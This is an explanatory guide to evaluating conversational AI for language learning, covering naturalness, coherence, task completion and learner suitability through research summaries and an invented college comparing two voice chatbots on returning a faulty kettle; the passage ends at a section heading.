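# How to evaluate conversational AI for language learning: naturalness, coherence, task completion and learner suitability

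## What a language-learning chatbot is, and what an evaluation of one must show

A language-learning chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, in writing or aloud, with someone learning a foreign language. Learners use them to practise when no human speaker is available, and schools buy them to give a class more speaking time than one teacher can provide. Researchers built the first ones in the early 1980s. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

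Language-learning chatbots belong to the research field of computer-assisted language learning (CALL). *Dialogue Systems for Language Learning* (Bibauw, François and Desmet, 2022) defines the field's conversational branch, dialogue-based CALL, as any system in which a learner exchanges several turns with an automated agent and the exchange is itself the learning task. This definition excludes a video call with a pen friend, because the other speaker is human, and a vocabulary quiz, because its items stand alone. It also excludes an animated helper that gives hints on a grammar worksheet, because the worksheet is the exercise and the talk only supports it. If the conversation is the exercise, the evaluator has to judge the conversation itself, and a list of corrections at the end is not a substitute.

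Bibauw, François and Desmet (2015), in *Dialogue-based CALL*, had earlier set a stricter condition: learners must be able to change the outcome by what they freely say or type. That ruled out branching dialogues, in which the learner picks a line from a menu. The 2022 chapter lets them back in as one of four types, which differ in how tightly the system limits the learner:

- Narrative systems offer a choice of ready-made lines.
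- Form-focused systems fix the meaning and leave the learner to get the grammar or pronunciation right.
- Goal-oriented systems set a situation and a task, such as booking a flight, and leave the wording open.
- Reactive systems have no goal and respond to whatever arrives.

A language model can be any of these types, depending on its developer's instructions. A general assistant that a learner opens with no task in mind works as a reactive system. Bibauw and colleagues criticize this arrangement, comparing it to telling two learners to "speak together" without giving them a topic.

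### Partner or tutor, text or voice

A language-learning chatbot can act as a conversation partner, which only talks with the learner, or as a tutor, which also corrects, explains and guides. One program may switch between these roles within a minute, but the evaluator needs to know which role they are evaluating, because the same behaviour can be good in a tutor and bad in a partner. For example, it would be strange for a chatbot playing a shop assistant to interrupt a customer to correct a past tense, but a tutor should not let the same mistake pass ten times.

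Text chatbots are technically simpler than voice systems, which come in two designs. The older design is a chain of modules, which Bibauw and colleagues illustrate with a customer at a till. Speech recognition transcribes the customer's question, "Can I have a plastic bag, please?" A second module labels this as a request and picks out the item. A third tracks the situation (the customer is paying) and selects the next action, which is to agree and hand over the bag. A fourth puts the action into words, "Of course. Here you are", and speech synthesis reads them aloud. In current chains, a language model usually does the three middle jobs in one step.

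In the newer design, a single model takes in the learner's speech and produces speech in return, without needing a transcript in between. Such a model can in principle respond to hesitation or tone, which a transcript mostly loses. However, a chain of separate components is easier to inspect. If a learner says that a kettle is "leaking" and the recogniser writes "licking", the transcript shows where the error began. It may also show that the recogniser corrected the learner's grammar, so that the language model never received the mistake it was supposed to correct. With a single model, the evaluator has to record the audio and transcribe it separately.

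Companies build customer-service bots to settle a request in as few turns as possible, but Bibauw and colleagues point out that language practice calls for longer conversations. An evaluator who scores language-learning chatbots higher for completing a task in fewer turns will therefore favour those that give learners less practice.

### What the early evaluations measured

Early evaluators mostly asked whether chatbots produced correct language. In *The linguistic accuracy of chatbots*, Coniam (2014) had a teacher of English as a second language chat with five well-known programs for about three hours each, using set questions and statements like those a learner might produce. Three of the five gave grammatically acceptable answers around 90% of the time, but the rate fell below 60% when the answers also had to make sense. The study had two limits that later evaluators could easily repeat.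 The person chatting was a teacher rather than a learner, and set questions show little about how well a chatbot sustains a ten-minute conversation.

The other early measure was how closely a chatbot resembled a person. Hobbyists entered chatbots in contests modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell program from human. Bibauw and colleagues (2015) credit those contests with helping to inspire many amateur chatbots. Passing for human is a doubtful goal for a learning tool, because a program can do well at it by joking and changing the subject, neither of which a learner struggling to be understood needs.

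In 2022, Bibauw and colleagues judged that satisfactory conversation on any topic was still far off, but language models achieved it soon afterwards. Correct grammar and sensible replies no longer distinguish a good product from a bad one, and the remaining differences are harder to score.

### A college and two chatbots

A fictional college teaches English to adults in the evening. Its learners, the two chatbots described here and all figures about them are also invented. The course has sixty learners at levels A2 to B1, which roughly means they can manage simple everyday exchanges and are beginning to cope with less predictable ones. The college can afford one voice chatbot. Chatbot A is a direct speech system that plays a shop assistant and never leaves the role. It answers quickly and idiomatically. Chatbot B is a chain system that speaks more slowly, in short sentences, and steps out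 of the role to correct mistakes, so it acts as both conversation partner and tutor. In the exercise for both chatbots, the learner must return an electric kettle that was bought on Saturday and does not heat, and get a refund or a replacement.

The college wants to judge four qualities. Naturalness is how close the chatbot comes to what a competent speaker would say, and how they would say it, in the target situation, which is the real-life conversation the learner is practising for. Coherence is how well each turn fits what both sides have already said. Task completion is whether the learner reaches the goal of the exercise by using the language. Learner suitability is whether the chatbot's language, pace and help fit the individual learner.

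Naturalness, coherence, task completion and learner suitability are all desirable, but they can conflict. Suppose an A2 learner opens with "I buy this kettle here Saturday and it not work." Chatbot A replies, "Oh no, they've been a nightmare, those. Have you got the receipt on you, or shall I just pop the refund back on your card?" A real assistant in an English shop might well say that, and it follows sensibly from the complaint. But the learner may not know this use of "nightmare", or "on you", or "pop". A worse problem is that the chatbot has offered the refund before the learner asked for it. The learner says "yes" and the software logs a completed task, although the learner has practised only one sentence of complaining.

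Chatbot B replies, "I'm sorry. What happens when you switch it on?" This is plainer, and now the learner has to describe the fault. After the learner does so, B says, "Good. We say 'I bought', not 'I buy'. When did you buy it?" The correction may well help, though no shop assistant would make it. The question is incoherent because the learner has already said Saturday.

If the college scored each quality from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores, A and B might get the same result. The college needs to know that A does the learner's work and B forgets what the learner said, but the average would not show this. A developer could probably fix either fault, but each would need a different fix.

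### Levels, scores and agreement

The labels A2 and B1 come from the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which describes what a person can do with a language at each of six levels: A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. According to the Companion Volume to the Council of Europe's *CEFR*, A2 learners can use short memorised phrases in predictable situations, but "frequent breakdowns and misunderstandings" are to be expected in non-routine ones. At B1, the Council of Europe lists being able to "make a complaint" and cope with less routine situations on public transport. Returning a broken kettle therefore sits on the border between the college's two levels. An A2 learner who gets stuck halfway through is performing at the expected level, and the evaluator should look at what the chatbot does next.

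A learner's level can also differ from one activity to another. A Council of Europe overview of the scales has separate entries for conversation, information exchange, and obtaining goods and services, so a learner whom the college placed in B1 based on a grammar test may be well below that level at a shop counter. A vendor's "B1 mode" also needs checking, because the label is a claim about the chatbot's language.

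A construct is the quality that a measure should capture, such as naturalness. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) are unusually clear about what their benchmark, *L2-Bench*, measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and theirs has more than 1,000 items on teaching English as an L2, a second or foreign language. They name the construct, "second language learning experience design", and say that whether learners learn more is out of scope. The best of the nine models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 85.5%. The college could reasonably cite that figure if it wanted help with planning lessons, but not for the kettle exercise, because each item is a single request and a single response,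 with no conversation to judge.

Human ratings raise a different problem, which is that two raters will agree on some items by luck. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two teachers at the college label 100 of chatbot A's replies as suitable or unsuitable for A2. Both call 85 suitable and 5 unsuitable, and they disagree on the other 10, with each teacher calling five of those suitable. They agree on 90% of the replies, but each teacher called 90 of the 100 suitable, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 by chance. This gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The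 teachers agree easily on the ordinary replies but poorly on the difficult ones, which are the reason the college used two raters. Even a high κ would not show that the labels are right, because two fluent speakers can both call a reply easy when the learner would find it hard.

To compare groups of learners, researchers use an effect size, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread:

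d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation pools the spread of both groups. The variant g shrinks d slightly to correct for small samples. If learners who practised with a chatbot average 13 out of 20 on a role play, the other learners average 12, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.25. If the learners were closer in ability and the standard deviation were 2, the same one-point difference would give a d of 0.5. For the same gain in points, the college's mixed group will therefore tend to produce smaller effect sizes than a uniform class would.

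An effect size also means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group did. Edgell and colleagues cite a trial by Meyer and colleagues, with 459 participants, in which feedback from a language model improved revisions of English essays by d = 0.19 compared with no feedback. This gives a school some reason to choose machine feedback over none, but does not show whether it is better than a teacher's comments.

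### Writing down the claim

Before anyone scores a conversation, the college should therefore write down, in a sentence or two, what it hopes to be able to conclude. The idea is an old one in CALL. Carol Chapelle, an applied linguist whose work has shaped how the field evaluates its tools, held in a 2001 book that an evaluation should end in an argument that a task is "appropriate for particular learners at a given time" (quoted in Shetye, 2024, *An Evaluation of Khanmigo, a Generative AI Tool*). By 1986, she and Joan Jamieson had already objected to studies that treated computer instruction as one thing and students as all alike, as Blin and Hubbard (2025) recount in *Carol Chapelle and Technology for Language Learning*.

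A usable claim names the learners, the use, the comparison and the decision that depends on it. After a demonstration, the college's staff said, "Chatbot A is good for speaking practice." No result could show this claim to be false. The college's second attempt is "Adults at A2 to B1 who practise at home for ten minutes twice a week for eight weeks will be better able to return a faulty purchase to a human shop assistant if they use chatbot A than if they use chatbot B." The decision that depends on this claim is which licence to buy for next year.

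Different uses of a chatbot can need quite different evidence. According to Bibauw and colleagues, teachers see these systems as mainly useful for extra conversation outside class and for diagnosing what a learner can and cannot yet do. A chatbot that is pleasant to talk to may serve the first purpose but fail at the second, which requires an accurate assessment of the learner.

Evaluators tend not to compare a chatbot with what learners could do instead, although this comparison can reverse their conclusion. Comparing A with B shows which to buy, but not whether to buy either. If learners use the chatbot during lessons, it replaces practice with a classmate, so it should be compared with that. At home, most of them would otherwise not practise at all, so the right comparison is with no practice, which is easy to improve on. A teacher would probably do better than either chatbot minute for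 minute, but no teacher can give sixty people twenty minutes each a week, so a comparison with a teacher only makes sense once the college has fixed the hours or the budget.

How sure the college needs to be depends on the decision. A few teachers' opinions are enough to justify a free month's trial, but not a three-year contract or any plan to let the chatbot's scores count towards a grade.

### Chapelle's six criteria

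Even with a claim this specific, an evaluator can still overlook something, such as whether the learners own headphones. Chapelle's 2001 framework of six criteria is a good check against this. Shetye, a doctoral student in applied linguistics and a learner of French at about A2, applied the criteria to Khanmigo, a text tutor that the education charity Khan Academy built on the language model GPT-4. She studied French with Khanmigo for 17.5 hours.

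| Criterion | What it covers | Shetye's verdict on Khanmigo | What the college would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learning potential | Chances to notice and work on language form while communicating | Fully supported | Does the learner have to rephrase, and get useful feedback? |
| Learner fit | Match with the learner's level and other characteristics | Not supported | Can an A2 learner follow the shop assistant? |
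| Meaning focus | Attention to what people mean, as well as to form | Partially supported | Does the learner need to explain the fault to get a refund? |
| Authenticity | Likeness to tasks outside the classroom | Fully supported | Would a real return go like this? |
| Positive impact | Benefits beyond the language itself, such as better learning strategies and a sense of what is appropriate to say | Not supported | Do learners become readier to complain politely, and to ask for help? |
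| Practicality | Adequate money, equipment and support | Partially supported | Does it work on learners' phones, and who helps when it does not? |

Authenticity and learner fit conflict here as they did in the kettle exchange. Khanmigo produced realistic French on real subjects, but much of it would be too hard for a beginner. Edgell and colleagues object that the analysis, though well grounded in Chapelle's framework, relies on anecdotal experience, and they are right that one motivated specialist is a small sample. Some of the verdicts also depend on a generous reading. "Fully supported" under language learning potential means that Shetye saw plenty of opportunities to learn, but the study did not test whether anyone used them.

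Chapelle's framework allows for that difference. Stanford University's *An Invitation to CALL*, an online course by Philip Hubbard, explains that evaluators can apply the criteria by judgement, when they first choose software, or empirically, with data from students who have used it. Hubbard also advises finding out what the software does before forming an opinion of it. For the college, that means spending an hour writing down what A and B do when a learner falls silent, asks for a repetition or gives the wrong date.

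To make criteria observable, Jamieson, Chapelle and Preiss (2004), in *Putting principles into practice*, worked from principles of language learning to criteria, then to variables in course design, and finally to features a person can look for in a task. The college could do the same on a small scale. The principle might be that learners gain from input they can understand, the criterion learner fit, and the feature whether the chatbot rephrases in easier words or repeats the same sentence when a learner says "Sorry?". Two people can check this in a transcript and calculate κ for it. In *CALL Evaluation by Developers, a Teacher, and Students* (2005), the same team applied its six criteria at a community college in New York. The developers of an online English course, the teacher who used it and the students in the class largely agreed in their judgments of it, which were mostly positive.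 Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because Preiss worked for the course's publisher and people can agree that a course suits them without having learned much from it.

Blin and Hubbard note that Chapelle's framework leans heavily on theories that people acquire a language mainly through interaction that makes them adjust what they say. Hubbard's own scheme tries to stay neutral about how languages are learned, so that a teacher who believes in drills can use it too. Blin found that Chapelle's criteria did not address the tension between the individual and social sides of learning. Both still consider the work relevant, and Hubbard singles out its practicality criterion, which other frameworks lacked, because an otherwise valuable program will fail in a place that cannot support it. The theoretical slant does little harm when evaluating conversation practice, since anyone who chooses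 a chatbot for it already assumes that interaction helps people learn.

Once the college has written down its claim and criteria, it can see which evidence it needs and which it can skip. To find out whether A's language is too hard, it needs transcripts, two teachers and some learners who can say what they did not understand, but not a term-long experiment. To find out whether learners will keep practising at home, it needs usage records over several weeks; a staff-room demonstration is not enough. Testing the claim about returning a purchase to a person does require an experiment. The college must randomly assign learners to practise with A or B, then have them all face a person across a counter and try to return an item they have not rehearsed. Since most learners would otherwise not practise at home, the college also needs a group that gets neither chatbot until the following term.

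## Judging whether the conversation is natural

People who call a chatbot "natural" may mean any of three things. It may sound human enough for a listener to take it for a person. Its language may fit the target situation, so that a chatbot playing a shop assistant talks like one. Or it may organise talk as people do, mixing short and long turns, replying without odd delays, repairing misunderstandings quickly, and occasionally saying "mm-hm" while the other person is speaking.

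A chatbot can be natural in its sound, its language or its organisation of the conversation, and be poor at the other two. For example, a human-sounding voice can deliver sentences that belong in a brochure. Each meaning therefore needs its own measure: listeners' judgements for sound, counts compared with a collection of real talk for language, and timed recordings for organisation. The college defined naturalness as what a competent speaker would say in the target situation, and how they would say it. This definition covers language and organisation, and a chatbot can meet it without being mistaken for a person.

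### Sounding human

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test for speech. Volunteers recorded conversations, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, with nine voice systems. Then 397 players of an online game listened to these and to conversations between people, and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. They took the voice systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They took real people for human 87% of the time in English but only 70% in Chinese, so a system's score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

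Raters then scored the conversations on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The systems came close to people on logic and on remembering what had been said. They did worse on rhythm and emphasis, rarely said "um", and praised and thanked the other speaker too much. The players made these judgements by mid-September 2025, and newer systems may well fool more listeners.

The test does not assess timing. Li and colleagues equalised the gaps between turns and removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, which made the voices easier to compare. The result also depends on the listener. The players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. An A2 learner might miss the flat intonation that lets a fluent speaker recognise a machine. For the college, the voice matters mainly where it affects meaning. For example, a learner has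 to hear that "Would you like a refund or a replacement?" offers a choice, and two teachers can check that without a Turing test.

### Matching the language of the target situation

A corpus is a large, searchable collection of real texts or transcripts. With a suitable one, an evaluator can count the features that make a chatbot sound bookish instead of relying on an impression. Gablasova, Harding and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating chatbot authenticity in simulations of spoken interaction* on AiBC, a chatbot the British Council was developing for speaking practice. AiBC gives adults at B1 to B2 a workplace task, such as choosing a new sales strategy and defending the choice. Its prompt specified the casual but professional speech of a young British person, in turns of up to 35 words.

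The researchers first generated the chatbot's language with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran 100 simulated conversations for each of the six combinations, 600 in all. Each conversation had five turns, and a second bot took the learner's place.

Gablasova and colleagues report that this corpus has about 290,000 words, but the six sets in their table total 91,237. Based on the table, turns average 21 to 37 words, about what one speaker with a 35-word limit would produce. The larger figure may therefore include the second bot's turns, though the researchers don't explain the difference. The figure to use for the language under test is 91,237.

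The comparison used the British National Corpus 2014, which has about 100 million words of British English. About 11 million of these come from informal conversation between friends, relatives and acquaintances. The comparison also included drama and TV scripts, online writing, newspapers and academic prose, to show what a chatbot's language resembles if it doesn't resemble conversation.

The analysis started broadly, with groups of linguistic features that tend to occur together. For example, contractions, present-tense verbs and the word "you" often appear in the same texts, as do passives, prepositions and abstract nouns. A statistical method called multidimensional analysis turns these groups into scales and places each kind of text on every scale. On the main scale, informal conversation was at one end and official documents were near the other. All six chatbot settings fell between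 scripts and online writing.

The next measures were single features, including lexical density, the share of words that carry content (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs). "The replacement kettle arrives Thursday" has four content words out of five, or 0.80. "I can get you a new one by Thursday" means much the same but has three out of nine, or 0.33, which gives a listener more time to take it in.

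| Feature | Informal speech | Scripts | Academic prose | Six chatbot settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical density | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Stance markers ("I think", "maybe") per 1,000 words | 15.6 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| Pragmatic markers ("oh", "well", "okay") per 1,000 words | 50.0 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 0 to 4.3 |
| Amplifiers and downtoners ("absolutely", "almost") per 1,000 words | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0 to 1.2 |

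The widest gap is in pragmatic markers. People use one about every 20 words in conversation, but several of the chatbot settings produced none.

The last step covered one speech act, the reply to someone who has apologised for a mistake. The chatbots gave 281 such replies in 27 different forms. Fourteen of the forms occur in the corpus's informal speech and five only in its other sections. The paper's table lists eight that occur nowhere in the corpus, among them "Oh, a twist" and "That's a needed clarification", although its text gives the number as ten. The chatbots used each of those eight once and "No worries" 193 times. About 87% of the replies took a form that British speakers use in conversation. An evaluator who counted only the different forms would have missed that the chatbots were repetitive far more often than they were strange.

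GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and the prompt came from an early stage of AiBC's development, so these figures do not describe any product the college could buy today. Friends chatting at home are also an imperfect model for a meeting at work, so some of the gap may come from the situation rather than the AI. The method is more relevant today than the figures, and so is the finding that settings had unpredictable effects. Temperature 0 gave the lowest lexical density with GPT-3.5 and the highest with GPT-4, so an evaluator has to test the exact version that learners will use.

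Later models have not closed the gap completely. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares language models playing medical patients with people who play patients for training. The people used 1.12 interjections per turn, including fillers and hesitations, and every model used significantly fewer. The models also differed from people in other ways that a single naturalness score would not show. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to people in reply length but used a more varied vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closer to people in how much it repeated words, but its replies were longer.

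### Organising talk as people do

A transcript that shows only words can't reveal whether someone waited three seconds before saying them. Researchers in conversation analysis transcribe recordings in much finer detail, marking overlaps, cut-off words and silences to a tenth of a second, and then study what each turn does. Voss and Waring (2025), in *When ChatGPT can't Chat*, drew on this tradition and on 15 recordings of people talking with AI to propose three principles of natural talk:

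- **Emergence.** Speakers build the conversation as they go, so turns vary in size, people correct themselves halfway, and the topic can change.
- **Indexicality.** Turns rely on shared context, through words such as "it", "that one" and "so".
- **Recipient design.** A speaker shapes each turn for this listener at this moment.

Chatbots tend to break all three, according to the summary in Massaro and Wicker (2025), *Stylistic (A)synchrony in Human-Machine Dyadic Interaction*. They speak in complete sentences or paragraphs, and repeat the other speaker's nouns where a person would say "it". Chatbot B broke the third principle when it asked for the day of purchase, which the learner had already given.

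In a follow-up, *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT*, Waring (2026) compared 30 recordings of learners talking with ChatGPT and 30 of learners talking with proficient English speakers. Every conversation used the same scenario, two classmates meeting on a Monday. The human partners mixed single words, phrases and full sentences, often with no gap between turns. In the extracts Waring analyses, ChatGPT's turns nearly always contained several such units, and silences were common. One learner described a relaxing weekend and said she would like another. ChatGPT waited 1.8 seconds and then responded warmly. Between people, a silence like that usually signals disagreement or trouble, so the learner was practising with a misleading signal.

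ChatGPT also had a narrow range of moves. It would praise what the learner said, give a reason for the praise and ask another question. When one learner stopped mid-sentence and was silent for three seconds, it answered "that sounds great". When another said they had seen *Moby Dick*, it replied that *La Bohème* was a classic. A person would probably have asked "What was that?" Waring explains that ChatGPT prioritizes keeping the conversation going over making sure both sides understand.

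Waring also sees benefits. Learners told longer stories, asked their own questions, and asked ChatGPT to repeat itself or slow down, all of which are rare in a classroom. Learners also had room for longer stories and questions in the recordings with people, so this is an advantage over lessons, not over a human partner. The study uses selected extracts, which don't show how often each problem occurred.

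*Human- versus artificial intelligence-delivered roleplay tasks for assessing interactional competence* (Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues, 2025) compared role plays that 75 university students in Japan did with human tutors and with an AI agent. Speakers maintained mutual understanding with both kinds of partner, but there were more overlaps and more gaps between turns with the AI. Both studies therefore found odd timing. Failures of understanding like the *Moby Dick* one may depend more on the system and the task.

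#### Style over several weeks

People who talk together often begin to match each other's style. Massaro and Wicker looked for this in seven weeks of written chats between ChatGPT and one learner, who was getting help with scientific writing. Both began formally and carefully. By the end, the learner was typing fragments without capitals or punctuation and had stopped saying thank you or goodbye, while ChatGPT was still producing polished paragraphs. The change was most noticeable in week five, when ChatGPT repeatedly failed to incorporate the learner's corrections.

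Massaro and Beccia (2025), in *Co-Adaptation in Human–Machine Interaction*, suggest that ChatGPT's unnatural turns may have kept its style and the learner's from converging, and that the learner's short messages gave it little style to adapt to. They also report that the two stayed closely aligned on topic throughout, so the conversation kept working even as their styles diverged. Another, simpler possible explanation for the divergence is that people get less formal with any tool they use every week. One learner's case can't settle the cause, but it does show that a single demonstration is too short to reveal how learners will end up talking to a chatbot.

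#### Measuring the delay

The most common gap between turns in human conversation is under 200 milliseconds, so listeners must be planning their answer before the other person has finished. A vendor's response time figure can be shorter than the wait a user experiences. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played identical recordings to three voice agents and timed the silence at the listener's end. Two of the agents were chains of separate components, built with the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. Their median delays were 2.6 and 3.1 seconds, and the delays in their own logs were 9% and 22% shorter than the real wait.

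The other agent used GPT-Live, a speech model that can listen while it speaks. OpenAI says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. Other companies have been able to build it into their products since September, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The agent's median delay was 2.4 seconds, too close to Pipecat's to count as a clear improvement. OpenAI's published figure is 0.8 seconds, and most of the difference was the time the audio took to travel to the company's service and back.

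GPT-Live did better with short acknowledgements. Pipecat and LiveKit, on their default settings, stopped at almost every "uh-huh" and often treated it as an answer. When the recorded speaker said "ok" over the agent, 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls ended with an agreement registered, compared with none for GPT-Live. Popoca Moran and colleagues used recordings of one speaker discussing freight prices in Mexican Spanish, so the exact times won't carry over to a language app, but the fault easily could. If a learner says "okay" to show that she is listening while chatbot B is still explaining the options, it might register that she has accepted a replacement kettle.

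### The same learners with a classmate and with a voice AI

*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of human and AI conversation partners for language learners. The analysis covered 78 learners of German from four universities in Belgium and the United States. They had to talk with a partner to find the differences between two versions of a drawing of a haunted house, an information-gap task in which each speaker holds information that the other needs. Every learner discussed four rooms with a classmate and four with a voice AI, after first describing each set alone. Some started with the classmate and others with the AI. The AI ran on gpt-realtime, an OpenAI speech model, and worked from written descriptions of the rooms.

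| Average per learner | With a classmate | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 764 seconds | 608 seconds |
| Learner's turns | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Words per learner turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Learner's floor share | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Learner's delay before speaking | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| Share of the learner's own turns spent pausing | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Floor share is the proportion of the conversation that the learner spends speaking. Multiplying it by the length of the conversation gives the learner's speaking time, which was roughly six minutes with the classmate and less than four with the AI. The AI took up more of the time than a classmate did, even though the researchers had told it to keep to one or two sentences per turn. So a developer's instruction to "let the learner talk" is not evidence that the learner will get to talk.

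The 0.48 doesn't show how evenly the classmates shared the conversation. Both students in each pair count towards the average, so it will be close to one half whenever there is little silence or overlap. If one student in every pair spoke for 80% of the time and the other for 16%, the average would still be 0.48. The 0.37 is more informative because only one of the two speakers was a learner.

The delay in the table is the learner's, not the AI's. Learners took about twice as long to start after the AI had spoken. Scheinberg and colleagues attribute this to the AI's longer, denser turns. Once learners started, they spoke at greater length and paused less. The researchers compare the result to a monologue with support.

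They also measured uptake, the learner's reuse of language that the partner has just supplied. They counted a word if the partner had said it first and the learner had not used it in the earlier solo description, and they excluded very common words. The AI introduced 79.6 new words on average, and a classmate introduced 36.4. Learners reused a larger share of the classmate's words (16.2% against 9.3%), but the type of partner made no reliable difference once the analysis adjusted for how much each side had said.

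For grammar, Scheinberg and colleagues tracked combinations such as *mit dem Hund* ("with the dog"), where the preposition determines the form of the article. Learners reused more of these patterns from the AI's recent speech (5.2) than from a classmate's (3.2), even when the researchers compared equal amounts of input. Their accuracy was about the same with both partners. The researchers conclude that regular, complete sentences are easier to borrow from. But each pattern includes a particular noun, so a learner who says *mit dem Hund* after the AI may have copied the phrase without learning the dative. The pictures could also have prompted the same phrase from both speakers, and nobody tested the learners again later.

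Most learners liked the AI more than they had expected to. Among the 55 who completed both surveys, those who paused less within their turns were more satisfied. This doesn't show that fluent practice causes satisfaction, because more able learners probably pause less and enjoy speaking more with any partner. Neither floor share nor uptake predicted satisfaction, so a college that asks only "Did you enjoy it?" could get a positive answer about a chatbot that leaves learners little time to speak.

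Some of the difference in timing may come from missing nods and glances, because classmates could see each other, in person or on Zoom, while the AI had only audio. The study also used only one model, one voice and one task. The classmates were themselves learning German, so the human figures reflect good classroom practice and are a poor guide to how a German shop assistant would talk.

### How natural practice should be

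Researchers disagree about what to do with findings like these. Gablasova and colleagues want chatbots to sound more like real conversation. Learners have to cope with fillers, hesitations and loosely built sentences outside class, and a chatbot that leaves these out gives them a false picture of speech. Densely packed sentences are also harder to process, so tidy language may not always be easier for learners.

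Scheinberg and colleagues reject the aim of making AI talk more human. They would have learners practise grammar with AI, because its speech is regular and patient, and practise interrupting, clarifying and competing for a turn with classmates. Waring, who documented many of the faults, accepts that hearing the same few conversational moves repeatedly may help learners to make those moves well. Waring also thinks chatbots are most useful where learners rarely meet proficient speakers.

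The disagreement is about whether practice with a regular, patient partner prepares learners for an irregular, impatient one. None of these studies tested this, so for now the evaluator has to go back to the written claim. The college's claim is about returning a purchase to a human shop assistant, so at some point its learners need to practise with short turns, interruptions and a few unexpected replies, though they don't have to start with these. If the claim were about using past tenses accurately, a chatbot that speaks like a textbook would be much more acceptable.

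Natural language and easy language also conflict less than the argument implies. Competent speakers adjust to their listeners, a principle called recipient design. A considerate assistant who hears "it not work" will drop the slang and slow down, so chatbot A's "shall I just pop the refund back on your card?" looks less natural as a reply to a learner. The college should therefore compare the chatbot with an assistant who is serving a learner. How far the chatbot should simplify is a separate question about difficulty.

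### Choosing a reference and features

The college can turn this into a small study of its own.

1. **Describe the target situation.** The college writes down who is speaking to whom, where and for what purpose. Here, a shop assistant is serving an adult customer with A2 to B1 English who wants to return a kettle.
2. **Find or record a reference.** Conversation between friends from a national corpus is a poor match for a shop counter. The college could ask two people with shop experience to act out the return with ten learners each and, with everyone's consent, record all twenty role plays.
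3. **Add a contrast.** A page of customer-service emails or a scene from a textbook will show whether a chatbot that misses the target is drifting towards writing.
4. **Choose a few features, each with a reason.** Turn length and floor share matter because they decide how much the learner speaks, and pragmatic markers because learners must recognise them. The features also have to be common enough to count. If the assistants produce 2,000 words in total, the rates for informal speech predict about 100 pragmatic markers but only eight amplifiers and downtoners, too few for a comparison.
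5. **Record the chatbots as learners will use them.** That means the same phones, the same settings and real learners, over more than one session. The college should time the delay from the audio at the learner's end, and have someone say "uh-huh" while the chatbot is speaking.
6. **Compare with the range of human speakers, then read the transcripts.** People differ, so one human average is too narrow a target. Counts also miss things. Someone should read every reply to one speech act, such as the learner's first complaint, and mark any that a shop assistant would not say.

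In this invented example, the two assistants average 7 and 13 words per turn, while chatbot A averages 19 and chatbot B averages 11. B takes 2.6 seconds to reply, whereas the assistants usually take no more than one, and B uses almost no pragmatic markers. A talks too much for the situation, and B is slow and rather bookish. The college could ask both vendors to change their prompts to shorten A's turns and give B an occasional "right" or "oh", then repeat the recordings. B's delay probably comes from its chain of components, which changing the prompt won't fix, so the teachers would have to decide whether their learners can tolerate it.

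## Judging coherence within and across turns

A coherent turn fits what the learner and the AI have already said, whether a second ago or last month, so the evaluator has to check coherence at three ranges. The faulty examples in this section are invented.

- **The last turn.** The learner asks, "How long I wait for the money?" and the chatbot replies, "We open at nine."
- **The whole conversation.** The chatbot offers a refund early on, then explains three turns later that the shop never gives refunds. Each reply may fit the turn just before it.
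- **Separate sessions.** On Tuesday a tutor corrects "I have bought it on Saturday" to "I bought it on Saturday". On Thursday it corrects the learner back.

Whether forgetting between sessions is a fault depends on the chatbot's role. Chatbot A plays a shop assistant meeting a new customer, so it does not need to remember the kettle from last week's session. Chatbot B also works as a tutor, so it should remember what it has taught.

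Researchers have not agreed on a definition of coherence. After a 2021 workshop, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) noted in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that most large rating projects invented their own schemes, often using different names for the same quality. Two vendors' "coherence scores" may therefore measure different things.

The college also needs a rule for what counts as a contradiction. *PICon* (2026), a test of chatbots that play characters, counts only clear conflicts. If a statement can be read as consistent with earlier turns, the evaluator must read it that way. *RankJudge* (2026) looks for subtler cases, as when "primary factor" later becomes "one of several factors". *PICon*'s rule is probably easier for two teachers to apply consistently, and they can list doubtful cases separately. A justified change of mind is not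 a contradiction. For example, an assistant who promises a refund may withdraw the offer after learning that the kettle is four years old.

### When the learner meant something else

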